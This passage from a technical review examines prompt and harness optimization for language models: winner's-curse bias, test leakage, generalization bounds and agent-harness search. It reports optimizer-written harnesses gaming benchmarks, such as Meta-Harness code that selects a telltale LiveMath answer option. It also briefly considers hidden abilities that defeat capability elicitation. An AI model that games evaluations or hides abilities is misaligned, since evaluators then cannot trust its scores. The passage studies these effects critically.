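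That AIME experiment shows most clearly that a failed search doesn't prove a model lacks an ability. GEPA's prompt scored 46.9%, no better than the original, and training on all 30 problems hardly helped. But the better prompt that Gao and colleagues found also raised the score on the 2026 competition, from 54.4% to 62.2%. GEPA found no gain even when it used the same two problems for training or validation. An evaluator with only GEPA's results might have wrongly concluded that prompts made no difference.

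Optimization may also add nothing because the proposer, the model that writes new prompts, is too weak. Singhal and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter proposer to read a target model's failures and write a better prompt. On a set of puzzles, the proposer's prompts beat the original by 5.5 points before this training and by 16.8 points after it. The target model was the same throughout, so the smaller gain reflected the proposer's limits. After training, the proposer's prompts averaged 51.6%, compared with 44.8% for prompts by gpt-5.6-sol, a much stronger general model.

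For some questions, none of the prompts a search tries makes a difference. Singhal and colleagues removed training questions that the model answered correctly no more often with good prompts than with poor ones, which cut some datasets by up to half. Optimization also can't improve a score that is already perfect, as when qwen3.8-flash solved all 60 AIME problems in Yang and Li's test.

A null result on a large test set can show that a particular search didn't find a much better prompt, but it doesn't put an upper limit on how well other prompts might perform. As with soft prompts, the result means more if the same search succeeds on a task with known headroom. The successful task in the coin-flip study served this purpose by accident. All six methods found the gain there, so they could at least find a missing format. Running the search on a model with a deliberately hidden ability would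 be a stricter check. If the search can't recover that ability, its failure to elicit a dangerous capability shouldn't reassure anyone that the model lacks it.

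## Why do optimized scores overstate the real gain?

Chen's winning AIME prompt did much worse on the test problems than on the 15 validation problems that the search used to choose it. The test problems may have been harder, but selection probably explains part of the gap, because the highest of several noisy scores is too high on average, even when each score is unbiased.

### The best of several noisy scores

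Suppose candidate $k$ has true accuracy $a_k$ and a validation score of $m_k=a_k+e_k$, where the error $e_k$ averages zero. Let $w$ be the candidate with the highest score. Its score is at least as high as the score of the truly best candidate, so on average it is at least $\max_k a_k$. But its true accuracy can't exceed $\max_k a_k$. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[m_w]\ \ge\ \max_k a_k\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}[a_w].$$

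Statisticians call this bias the *winner's curse*, after auctions in which the winning bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

The bias is easy to calculate when all $K$ candidates are equally good. If each has true accuracy $p$ and its score comes from $n$ independent items, the best score averages about

$$p+\kappa_K\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the average value of the largest of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For 16 candidates, $\kappa_K$ is 1.77. If all 16 have a true accuracy of 60%, the standard error on 50 items is 6.9 points and the best score averages about 72%. The search seems to have gained 12 points, although every candidate is exactly as good as the seed. On 500 items the best score averages about 64%.

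Adding candidates increases the bias slowly. With 1,000 candidates instead of 16, $\kappa_K$ rises only to 3.24, and the bias on 50 items rises from 12 to about 22 points. Using four times as many items halves the bias.

### Why shared items reduce the bias

This calculation assumes the candidates' results are independent, as if each had its own random sample of items. But most optimizers score all candidates on the same items, which removes some of the noise. In the extreme case, two rewrites that give the same answers get the same score, so choosing between them adds no bias.

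If $\rho$ is the correlation between two candidates' results on an item, the bias shrinks to

$$\kappa_K\sqrt{\frac{(1-\rho)\,p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Two prompts that are each 60% accurate would differ in correctness on 48% of items if their results were independent. If they differ on only 12%, the correlation $\rho$ between their results is 0.75, and the best score among 16 such prompts, each tested on the same 50 items, averages 66% instead of 72%.

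The validation set as a whole may still be easier or harder than the test set. This difference also affects the seed's score, so much of it cancels out when the evaluator compares gains instead of final scores.

### When the candidates really differ

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, extended the calculation to candidates of different quality. In the searches they studied, a proposer writes $K$ rewrites of the current prompt in each round. If rewrite $k$ changes the true accuracy by $\Delta_k$, its measured gain is

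$$\hat\Delta_k=\Delta_k+c+\eta_k.$$

The error $c$ is the same for every rewrite in the round, because the search compares them all with the same current prompt on the same items. The error $\eta_k$ affects only one rewrite. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the true effects and $e$ that of the individual errors. In a slightly rearranged form, Hu and Tang's formula for the average overstatement of the best-scoring rewrite is

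$$\kappa_K\,\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}+\mathbb{E}[c],$$

where the last term is zero if the items are new. When the rewrites are all equally good, $s$ is zero and the first term is the same bias as before. When they differ by much more than the noise, the best rewrite usually wins on merit and the overstatement is small.

Suppose there are four rewrites, so $\kappa_K$ is 1.03, and their true effects have a standard deviation of 7 points. If the individual error on 16 items is also 7 points, the formula gives an overstatement of about 5 points. With 256 items, the error falls to 1.75 points and the overstatement to 0.4.

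The formula applies to the best-scoring rewrite before it is accepted or rejected. Accepting only rewrites that appear to beat the current prompt adds to the bias when most rewrites are harmful. For example, suppose there is one rewrite, it is truly 5 points worse than the current prompt, and the standard error is 5 points. The search will accept it 16% of the time, and in those cases it will appear 2.6 points better on average.

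Most rewrites in Hu and Tang's experiments were harmful. They had small Qwen models rewrite instructions for GSM8K and two classification tasks: TREC, which sorts questions into 50 types, and Banking77, which sorts bank customers' messages into 77. In some runs, they scored every rewrite on 600 held-out items. The first rewrite of a one-sentence starting prompt often helped, especially on TREC. After that, only 4–39% of rewrites improved on the current prompt, depending on the model and task, and the average rewrite lowered the score by 0.2 to 13.5 points. When the search chose among rewrites by their scores on 16 items, only 1–51% of the winner's measured lead over the average rewrite was real.

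### What happens over a whole search

Hu and Tang then ran a preregistered experiment, writing down their hypotheses and tests beforehand. Each search lasted 20 rounds, reused one validation set throughout, and accepted any rewrite that scored higher than the current prompt. The "excess" columns show the final prompt's validation score minus its held-out accuracy, in points. All figures are averages over eight runs.

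| Model and task | Held-out gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 256 items | Excess, 16 items | Excess, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

With 16 validation items, the final score was 13–20 points too high. With 256, it was 1–5 points too high, although the reduction on Banking77 narrowly missed statistical significance. On that task, the 16-item searches raised the validation score by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly. The larger validation set also led to better prompts on TREC, but made no significant difference on GSM8K.

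Reusing the validation set may also protect the search from some bad rewrites. Once a lucky prompt becomes the current prompt, later rewrites have to beat its inflated score. Hu and Tang call this possible effect *lock-in*. It can block real improvements, but when most rewrites are harmful, it mainly blocks harmful ones. In one test on TREC, they drew a new set of 64 validation items in every round. These searches accepted twice as many rewrites as searches that reused the same items, and a larger share of those rewrites were harmful. Their held-out gain was 14.4 points, compared with 21.3 when the items were reused. This is weak evidence because there were only three runs of each kind.

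Lock-in might explain why stricter acceptance rules didn't help. Hu and Tang tried three of them with 16 validation items:

- *McNemar's test* considers only the items on which the two prompts differ, and accepts a rewrite only if its lead is statistically significant. On TREC, the final held-out gain was 7.4 points lower than with the simple rule for the smaller model and 12.3 lower for the larger one, because 16 items rarely gave enough evidence to accept anything.
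- *Select-then-confirm* picks the best rewrite on half of the items and accepts it only if it also wins on the other half. Final gains were 1.6 points lower on average.
- A Bayesian rule shrinks each measured gain according to how much rewrites had helped in pilot runs. Final gains were 2.1 points lower on average.

The last two differences were not statistically significant. When Hu and Tang tested single decisions on new items, the Bayesian rule beat the simple rule by about 0.8 points per decision. That advantage disappeared in complete searches that reused a validation set.

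### How large is the overstatement in GEPA and MIPROv2?

Hu and Tang also ran two standard optimizers, with Qwen3.5-4B as the target and a 27-billion-parameter model as the proposer. GEPA had 2,250 rollouts, and MIPROv2 tuned only the instructions, in 24 trials. The table gives averages over five runs, and rounding accounts for differences of 0.1.

| Optimizer and task | Validation items | Gain on validation set | Held-out gain | Overstatement |
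|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 16 | 45.0 | 18.5 | 26.5 |
| GEPA, TREC | 256 | 17.0 | 19.0 | −1.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 18.8 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 256 | 4.5 | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 16 | 11.2 | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 256 | 12.1 | 11.4 | 0.7 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 16 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 6.6 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 256 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 2.4 |

GEPA's overstatement was larger partly because it compared more candidates. With 16 validation items its pool grew to 91 prompts, while MIPROv2 chose among at most 17. GEPA also uses validation scores to decide which prompts to rewrite, so luck on the validation set can build up over the search. GEPA's large overstatements were 1.1 to 1.9 times what Hu and Tang's formula predicted.

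A search can go well even when its validation score is misleading. GEPA's held-out gain on TREC was about the same with 16 validation items as with 256, because checking each prompt on fewer items let it try about ten times as many prompts. MIPROv2 had the same instructions to choose from in both cases, and the larger set doubled its held-out gain on TREC.

Optimized scores are most misleading when a prompt has little room left to improve. Hu and Tang restarted GEPA from a prompt it had already optimized. With 16 validation items, the validation scores implied a further gain of 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the held-out gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points, respectively. This does not mean that GEPA's published gains were inflated this much, because Agrawal and colleagues measured those on separate test sets and mostly used far more than 16 validation items.

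### Which answers change?

Mitra and Mahmud (2026) found a smaller gap in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*. They used GPT-5 to rewrite prompts for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini on five benchmarks, in up to three rounds. Across 17 edited prompts, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on validation items and 5.2 points on test items, so about a third of the gain didn't carry over.

The winner's curse probably doesn't explain all of this shortfall. No search compared more than three rewrites, and eight of the 17 searches simply returned the last one. The published scores imply that the average gain in those eight searches fell from 7.8 points on validation items to 3.4 on test items. The average gain fell only from 8.0 to 6.7 in the nine searches that returned the best-scoring rewrite. GPT-5 read the validation items from the second round on, so it could have fitted the prompts to them. The comparison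 is rough because Mitra and Mahmud ran each search once and most test sets had 30 to 66 items.

Their most extreme result came from a legal task, deciding whether a statement counts as hearsay. The new prompt raised GPT-4.1 mini's validation accuracy from 76% to 96%, but the model got only one more of the 49 test questions right. The prompt fixed seven answers and broke six, so it changed the result on more than a quarter of the test questions even though test accuracy barely changed.

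Some such changes would occur even with the same prompt. GPT-4o mini attempted the same 30 AIME problems twice with an identical prompt at temperature zero, and solved four the first time and three the second. Scoring the seed prompt twice shows how many answers change without any edit to the prompt.

### How test information gets into a search

A separate test set removes this bias only if nothing about its items has influenced the search. The most direct leak happens when the optimizer reads the test items. Mitra and Mahmud measured this on 64 hearsay questions, using an earlier version of their optimizer. Accuracy rose from 68.8% to 73.4% when they withheld the test items from the optimizer, and to 95.3% when they supplied those items as feedback.

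Benchmark items can also end up in the prompt itself. Mitra and Mahmud searched 19 final prompts for eight-word sequences from the benchmarks. Sixteen had none, and the other three contained only a common mathematical phrase or a true-or-false answer pattern. This check would miss a paraphrased question. Duplicates in a benchmark can also cause leaks, even when the evaluator splits it correctly. Hu and Tang found 12 TREC questions that appeared word for word in both their held-out set and their search pool, but removing them barely changed the results.

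Reusing a validation set gradually leaks information about its items into the search. This happens each time the search keeps one candidate and drops another, even if no prompt ever quotes the items. A final validation score therefore can't replace a test score.

A researcher who gets a disappointing test result might change the seed prompt, run the optimizer again and report the better result. This turns the test set into a validation set. If five runs produced prompts that were all 65% accurate, the best score on a 100-question test would be about 5.5 points too high on average if the results were independent, and less if the prompts mostly gave the same answers. OPRO and ProTeGi both had a milder version of this problem, because they reported the highest test score among several final prompts.

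The proposer may also have seen the benchmark during training. GSM8K has been public since 2021, so a recent model could write hints based partly on memorized test questions. The evaluator would need questions written after the proposer's training data ends, since a different split of the benchmark would have the same problem. New questions also won't reveal that a prompt was fitted to the grader's rubric if the same rubric grades the new answers.

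### What can theory guarantee?

There are so many possible prompts that a search could in principle find one that happens to fit almost any small validation set. In practice, optimizers mostly try prompts that resemble ordinary instructions, a tiny fraction of the total. *Generalization bounds* use this fact to limit how far a prompt's true error can exceed its measured error.

A standard version starts by assigning every prompt $q$ a probability $P(q)$ before looking at the scores, for example the probability that a language model would write it. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every prompt then satisfies

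$$\text{true error}\ \le\ \text{measured error}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(q)}+\ln\frac{m}{\delta}}{2m}},$$

where $m$ is the number of items. Because the limit covers all prompts at once, it also covers the one the search picks. Less likely prompts get a larger allowance for overfitting.

*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) applies this idea to prompts for detecting hate speech. Telling the language model what the task was made sensible prompts more probable, and the model then assigned "Is this hate speech?" a probability of about 1 in 36 million. With 160 items and 90% confidence, the formula above allows an extra error of 28 points for that prompt. It allows 53 points for a long prompt that the optimizer found by maximizing accuracy alone. If all 50-token prompts are treated as equally likely, it allows 131 points, which guarantees nothing because the error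 can't exceed 100 points.

Madras and colleagues used a related formula. Their best bound guaranteed an error below 46.8% for a prompt with a test error of 11.2%. This bound is too loose to replace a test set, but bounds for language models are often above 100%. Earlier bounds for prompts came much closer to the true error but needed far more data.

They also had the optimizer minimize the bound itself, which favored short, natural prompts. The prompt optimized for accuracy alone had an error of 8.7% on the search items and 14.1% on the test items. The prompt found by minimizing the bound, "Is this hate speech?", had errors of 13.1% and 11.2%. This fits the idea that natural prompts overfit less, but the confidence intervals for all the test errors overlapped.

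Another line of theory limits what a search can learn from a reused set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed an algorithm called Thresholdout, which gives the analyst a training set and keeps a second set hidden. In a prompt search, it would work roughly like this:

1. The optimizer asks for a candidate's score.
2. Thresholdout computes the score on both sets.
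3. If the two scores are close, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden items.
4. If they are far apart, it returns the hidden-set score with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget of such answers.

The noise provides *differential privacy*, which means that changing any one hidden item can barely change the probability of any response. This limits how much the search can learn about individual items, and therefore how much it can overfit to them.

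This protection takes a lot of data. In the simplest version of the guarantee, the privacy parameter is $2B/(\sigma n)$, where $B$ is the budget, $\sigma$ the scale of the noise and $n$ the number of hidden items. A smaller parameter means stronger protection. With a budget of ten answers and a noise scale of 3 points, reducing the parameter to 0.1 would take about 6,700 hidden items, which few prompt searches have.

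The number of items required grows more slowly than the length of the search. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) describes an efficient method that needs a number of items roughly proportional to the square root of the number of questions asked. Testing 100 times as many candidates would take about ten times as many items, instead of the 100 times as many needed if each candidate had a new set.

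### Remedies and what they cost

A larger validation set reduces overstatement but leaves less of the budget for finding candidates. At 2,250 rollouts, GEPA's pool held 91 prompts when the validation set had 16 items and nine when it had 256.

Scoring the seed and the final prompt on new items takes less compute. Hu and Tang did this with 64 items that the search had never used, which took 128 rollouts, a tenth of the number the 16-item searches used to score candidates. It removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. But the average true gain was only 6.2 points, so 64 items were often too few to show whether a prompt had helped. If two prompts get different results on 10% of items, it takes about 440 items for a 3-point gain to be twice its standard error. Even then, the result applies only to items like those in the test set.

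*Nested splits* help when data is scarce. The evaluator might divide the items into five parts, run the whole search on four, test the winning prompt on the fifth, and repeat until each part has served as the test set. This uses every item for testing without using any item in the search it tests. It requires five complete searches, which may return five different prompts. The average score therefore describes how well the search method works on this task, and any one prompt could be better or worse.

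In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) developed SIREN, a method that avoids repeating the search. It takes the shortlist of prompts from a finished search and a separate pool of items, which it splits in half at random. It weights each prompt based on its score on one half, then computes the weighted average of the prompts' scores on the other half. It does this for ten random splits, averages the results and calculates a confidence interval that allows for the uncertainty in the weights.

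In tests on mathematics and law questions with 11 open models, the best score on the shortlist averaged 1–3 points above the reference value for SIREN's weighted average. Much of that difference exists because the two numbers measure different things. With SIREN's default settings, a prompt that scores 5 points higher gets only about 5% more weight, so the result is close to the average score of the whole shortlist. When Zhang, Zhou and colleagues compared each method with its own target on new data, the average error was 0.22 points for picking the highest score and 0.24 for SIREN. In that test, picking the highest score was just as accurate at estimating the performance of the chosen prompt as SIREN was at estimating its weighted average. SIREN's guarantees apply only to one finished shortlist and don't cover how much another search might find.

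*PACE* (Shawn, 2026) tries to avoid accepting candidates that scored well by luck. It runs the new prompt and the current one on the same items and ignores every item on which both are right or both are wrong. On each remaining item, it bets half of its current wealth on the new prompt, starting with a wealth of 1. If only the new prompt is right, the wealth grows by half, and if only the current one is right, it halves. PACE accepts the new prompt once the wealth reaches 20. If the new prompt is no better, the wealth is not expected to grow, and the chance of it ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. This limit holds however often the search checks the result, so the search can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

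Shawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models with 40 validation items. In one experiment, the seed prompt contained a harmful instruction, and removing it gave a large real gain. The usual rule, which accepts any change that raises the score, accepted about three changes per run, and 30–42% of them didn't improve accuracy on separate items. PACE accepted only the real improvement. In another experiment, no large improvement was available and the models' answers varied randomly. The usual rule accepted 13–21 changes per run, of which 72–100% were useless or harmful, while PACE accepted fewer than one per run.

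The 1-in-20 limit applies to each candidate, so a search that tests 200 useless rewrites could still accept as many as ten on average. PACE also misses small gains. When only 18 points of improvement were available, it captured 14 on average. Even a perfect candidate has to win eight bets in a row before PACE accepts it, which is hard with very few items. Hu and Tang tried a similar betting test in exploratory searches on TREC with 16 validation items, and it never accepted a rewrite, while accepting any rewrite that scored higher produced a held-out gain of 15.8 points.

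## Do gains from optimizing a whole agent hold up?

A harness search can rewrite both the model's prompts and the code that calls the model. The winner's curse applies here too, and a harness can also raise its score by making extra attempts at every task or by storing the answers in its code.

### From prompts to agent code

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) uses a language model to write whole agents as Python programs, because code can express any combination of prompts, tools and model calls. In its method, Meta Agent Search, GPT-4 reads an archive of earlier agents and their scores, describes a new design, and writes it as a single function. The search runs this agent on validation questions, lets GPT-4 try up to five times to fix any errors, and adds the agent to the archive.

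One test used ARC puzzles, in which the solver must infer the rule that turns one colored grid into another. The search designed agents for GPT-3.5 using 20 validation questions. Its third iteration produced an agent that writes several answers, refines them and combines the best, and many later agents built on that idea. On other benchmarks, the discovered agents beat hand-designed ones by 13.6 points in reading comprehension and 14.4 in mathematics. Some of this gain may come from using more computation per question, although several of the hand-designed agents also called the model more than once per question.

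*AFlow* (2024) searches a tree in which each node is a complete workflow. It uses a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, which divides its effort between branches that have scored well and branches it has barely explored. The search can return to a blank template in any round, so it doesn't have to keep building on a poor early design.

### How Meta-Harness works

Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, replaced most of these search rules with a coding agent that decides for itself what to read and what to change. In their experiments, the proposer was Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.6. The loop is short:

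```
run each starting harness on the search set
save its code, scores and traces in a folder
repeat about 20 times:
    the proposer looks through the folders and reads what it wants
    it writes a few new harnesses
    for each new harness that passes a basic check:
        run it on the search set
        save its code, scores and traces in a new folder
keep the harnesses with the best trade-offs between score and cost
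run those on the test set
```

A typical run evaluates about 60 harnesses. A single evaluation can produce up to 10 million tokens of logs, far more than a model can read at once, so the proposer searches the files with ordinary command-line tools. In the most demanding experiment, it read a median of 82 files per round. Lee and colleagues estimate that GEPA works from about 8,000 tokens of feedback per evaluation.

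The logs let the proposer compare past edits. In one run, its first two harnesses each combined a code fix with a rewritten prompt, and both scored worse than the original. The proposer guessed that the prompt changes had caused the drop and tested the code fixes separately. It later switched to adding a feature without altering the existing code, and the result was the best harness of the run.

Lee and colleagues also varied what information the proposer was given in a text-classification task. The best harness reached 41.3% on the search set when the proposer had only code and scores, 38.7% when written summaries of the runs were added, and 56.7% when it had the full traces. The benefit of traces was much clearer here than in Zhou and Cheng's results for prompts, perhaps because a harness has more parts that can fail.

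The main results were as follows:

| Task | Target model | Compared with | Meta-Harness | Separate test set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification, three datasets | gpt-oss-120b | 40.9 (best hand-built harness) | 48.6 | Yes |
| Text classification, nine new datasets | gpt-oss-120b | 70.2 (same hand-built harness) | 73.1 | Yes |
| Olympiad mathematics | Average of five models | 37.5 (keyword search) | 38.8 | Yes |
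| Terminal-Bench 2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.7 (a starting harness) | 76.4 | No |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.7 (same starting harness) | 37.6 | No |

The text-classification gain held up on new items from the same datasets but shrank to 2.9 points on new datasets. In mathematics, the harness retrieves worked solutions from a collection of at least 500,000 solved problems. Its score was 4.7 points higher than with no retrieval, the gain the paper highlights, but only 1.3 points higher than with an ordinary keyword search of the same collection.

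The Terminal-Bench results are weaker evidence because the search and the final score used the same 89 tasks. An agent completes these tasks by typing commands, for example to compile old software or repair a database. Lee and colleagues explain that setting some tasks aside would have left too few to guide the search, and they checked the winning code for text copied from particular tasks. That check can't remove selection bias, and the 1.7-point gain with Opus 4.6 amounts to only about one and a half tasks.

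### Evidence that the gains are real

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) requires the proposer to predict which tasks each edit will fix and which it might break. The next round compares the predictions with the results and reverts edits that didn't work. The harness started with only a command-line tool, and ten rounds raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%, again on the same 89 tasks.

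They then ran the finished harness on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, without further search. The agent fixed two more bugs, which raised its score from 75.2% to 75.6%, and used 12% fewer tokens. The harness also raised the scores of three other model families by 5.1 to 10.1 points, but these gains were on the same 89 Terminal-Bench tasks used in the search.

The best case for harness search comes from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*. Here the target model improves its own harness, with no stronger model to help it. In each round:

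1. The agent attempts a set of "held-in" tasks.
2. The system groups the failures by what went wrong and how the agent's behavior contributed.
3. The model proposes several small edits, each aimed at one kind of failure.
4. The system runs each edited harness on the held-in tasks and on a "held-out" set whose traces the model never sees.
5. It accepts an edit if neither score falls and at least one rises, and merges the accepted edits.

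They tried three models on three benchmarks, including AppWorld, where an agent uses simulated apps to do everyday tasks. Scores rose on both sets of tasks in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. These are the held-out scores before and after, in percent. The number of held-out Terminal-Bench tasks is inferred from the published percentages.

| Benchmark | Held-out tasks | MiniMax M2.5 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | GLM-5 |
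|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 21 | 40.5 → 61.9 | 23.8 → 38.1 | 42.9 → 57.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 33 | 34.8 → 40.9 | 18.2 → 39.4 | 48.5 → 50.0 |
| AppWorld | 90 | 45.6 → 55.0 | 20.0 → 44.4 | 41.1 → 77.8 |

The held-out tasks are a validation set, because step 5 uses them to decide which edits to keep. The rule rejects any edit that lowers either score, which helps explain why none of the nine combinations got worse. Some of the smaller gains could be luck. For example, GLM-5's improvement on SWE-bench Verified is one more success in 66 attempts.

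Luck can't plausibly explain GLM-5's gain on AppWorld. Its score on all the tasks rose from 44.4% to 85.0%. On the 90 held-out tasks, it rose by almost 37 points, about seven times the standard error of a score on that many tasks. The edits mostly made the agent retrieve all the relevant records from an app and finish tasks the way the benchmark requires. The original harness was deliberately minimal, though, so a programmer who had read a few failed runs might have made similar changes.

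### Does harness search beat trying again?

A harness search runs the agent many times. An evaluator could spend the same computation on repeated attempts at the tasks, with the original harness. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared these options on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the same 89 tasks. They gave each of four methods five attempts per task:

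- *Parallel sampling* makes five independent attempts and picks one.
- *Sequential refinement* lets each attempt build on the previous one.
- *Harness evolution* improves one harness for all the tasks, using the method of Lin, Liu and colleagues.
- *Harness scaling* revises the harness separately for each task.

The table gives averages over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. In the first column, the agent had no access to the tests that decide whether a task is solved, so the model had to judge its own work. The second column gives the share of tasks solved by at least one of the five attempts when the agent could use the tests as feedback.

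| Method | Final answer, no tests | Any of five attempts, with tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness, one attempt | 68.2 | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 85.6 |

Harness evolution scored lower than parallel sampling both when the methods got credit for any successful attempt (79.0% against 82.0%) and when neither had the tests (67.4% against 72.3%). These comparisons are fairer than the paper's most striking one, which is 69.7% against 82.0% with tests. There, parallel sampling used the tests to pick out a correct attempt, while the evolved harness made a single final attempt. Someone using the agent on a new problem usually wouldn't have the tests.

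An evolved harness could still be worth having if it worked on new tasks, because the search would only have to be run once. Wang and colleagues tested this by searching on 45 tasks, choosing a harness on another ten, and running it on the remaining 34. The average score stayed at 63.2%. Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 didn't change, and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. Doubling the search budget for Opus 4.6 didn't help.

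With only 34 tasks, the experiment could have missed a gain of a few points. It also used a smaller search than the original study, with half as many rounds and one attempt per task instead of at least two. Wang and colleagues also switched off a component that looks up public information about coding agents, because it could have imported solutions already fitted to the benchmark. Still, the experiment showed no sign of a gain near the 7 points that Lin, Liu and colleagues reported on the tasks used in their search.

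The edits help explain why. When Wang and colleagues revised the harness for individual tasks, many changes were notes about those tasks, such as which version of a program to install or which dataset columns to count. These notes saved time on tasks the agent could already do, but the hardest tasks remained unsolved.

### Where harness search won

The same study found large gains on ARC-AGI-3, a set of long games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. The score for each level is based on the squared ratio of human actions to agent actions, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as a person gets a quarter of the credit.

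Wang and colleagues started from a strong harness and compared sequential refinement with harness scaling, which let the agent change its own harness while it played. With Opus 4.8, the average score over 25 games rose from 43.3 to 59.3 when the agent could keep notes, and to 77.5 when it could also write tools and other parts of the harness. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the corresponding scores were 21.1, 25.9 and 38.2.

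In one game, the player had to match small symbols. GPT-5.6 Terra misread their size and, with notes alone, cleared one of six levels in 1,415 actions. When it could write tools, it wrote one that compared the symbols pixel by pixel and finished all six levels in 256 actions.

The two methods had the same limit of 2,000 game actions, but running a tool doesn't count as an action. Opus 4.8 ran its own tools about 132 times per game, so the two methods may have used different amounts of computation. On five longer games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, both methods had 12 hours. The advantage was smaller there, at 6.4 points for Opus 4.8 and 3.9 for GPT-5.4.

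Compared with Terminal-Bench, these games left the models much more room to improve and gave more frequent feedback. A tool written on the first level could also help on every later level, whereas in Terminal-Bench a note about installing one program is no use for repairing a database. The results show that an agent can adapt its harness to the game it is playing, but they don't show that one evolved harness would help with other games.

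### Splitting the gain into three parts

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, developed a way to estimate how much of a harness's gain comes from shortcuts and how much from extra computation. Let $S(H_0)$ be the score of the original harness on the search set and $S(\hat H)$ the score of the evolved one. The method adds two more harnesses:

- $H_0^{\text{scale}}$ is the original harness with as much computation as the evolved one uses. If the evolved harness makes ten times as many model calls, this version might run the original ten times and take a majority vote.
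- $\hat H^{\text{neutral}}$ is the evolved harness with any detected shortcuts switched off and everything else left alone.

The total gain, $S(\hat H)-S(H_0)$, is then the sum of three parts:

$$\begin{aligned}
T&=S(H_0^{\text{scale}})-S(H_0) &&\text{(test-time scaling)}\\
O&=S(\hat H)-S(\hat H^{\text{neutral}}) &&\text{(overfitting)}\\
G&=S(\hat H^{\text{neutral}})-S(H_0^{\text{scale}}) &&\text{(the remainder)}
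\end{aligned}$$

Suppose a search raises a score from 40% to 70%. Giving the original harness the same computation raises its score to 46%, and removing a shortcut from the evolved harness lowers its score to 52%. Then $T$ is 6 points, $O$ is 18 and $G$ is the remaining 6, so at most a fifth of the 30-point gain could be a general improvement.

An AI agent looks for the shortcuts and builds both comparison harnesses, and a person reviews its choices. Because the agent may miss a shortcut, $O$ is a lower bound on overfitting and $G$ is an upper bound on general improvement. $G$ also includes selection luck, because switching off a shortcut doesn't correct for having chosen the highest-scoring harness.

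Ding and colleagues applied this to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and search method. The methods were Meta-Harness, Agentic Harness Engineering and SkillOpt, which edits only a document of instructions. The search-set gain was statistically significant in 21 combinations. In those 21, overfitting accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and test-time scaling for 14%, leaving at most 32% for general improvement.

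The averages hide large differences between benchmarks. These figures come from averaging the published shares for each one:

| Benchmark | Combinations | Overfitting | Test-time scaling | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulator) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice research mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (listing many creative connections) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
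| SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

ALFWorld and LiveMath account for 13 of the 21 combinations, so the 54% depends heavily on which benchmarks the study included. A study that used only software bugs would have reported very little overfitting.

LiveMath had an obvious shortcut. In 21 of its 35 search questions, one option said that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proved. The option that said this was right every time. All three search methods found the pattern, and Meta-Harness wrote code that selected this option whenever it appeared.

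A normal test set wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the same option appears in 53 of the 124 test questions and is always the correct answer there too. With Meta-Harness's code, the smallest model answered all 53 correctly but only 31% of the others.

On CREATE, which rewards long and varied lists of answers, the harness from Meta-Harness made 20 calls to Claude Haiku 4.5 per item. The original harness achieved about half of the gain when given the same amount of computation.

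In the software results, one evolved harness included both a useful edit and a shortcut. It warned the agent when an editing command hadn't changed any file, which should help on almost any programming task. It also warned the agent when a fix added 12 or more lines, because successful fixes in the search set were short. The second warning could discourage a correct fix to a larger bug.

A large remainder doesn't guarantee that a gain will carry over. For two of the models on SWE-bench Verified, the method found no shortcuts or extra computation, so it assigned the entire gain to $G$. Yet both evolved harnesses did worse than the originals on held-out bugs. On the 48 bugs in the search set, they had fixed only four and six more than the originals, so luck is a likely explanation.

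Ding and colleagues also tried choosing the final Meta-Harness version by its score on a validation set. This raised the held-out score in 10 of 16 cases and lowered it in the other six. On average, it added about 8 points on both ALFWorld and SWE-bench Verified, but less than one point on LiveMath, whose validation set contains the same shortcut.

### Did the model or the code earn the score?

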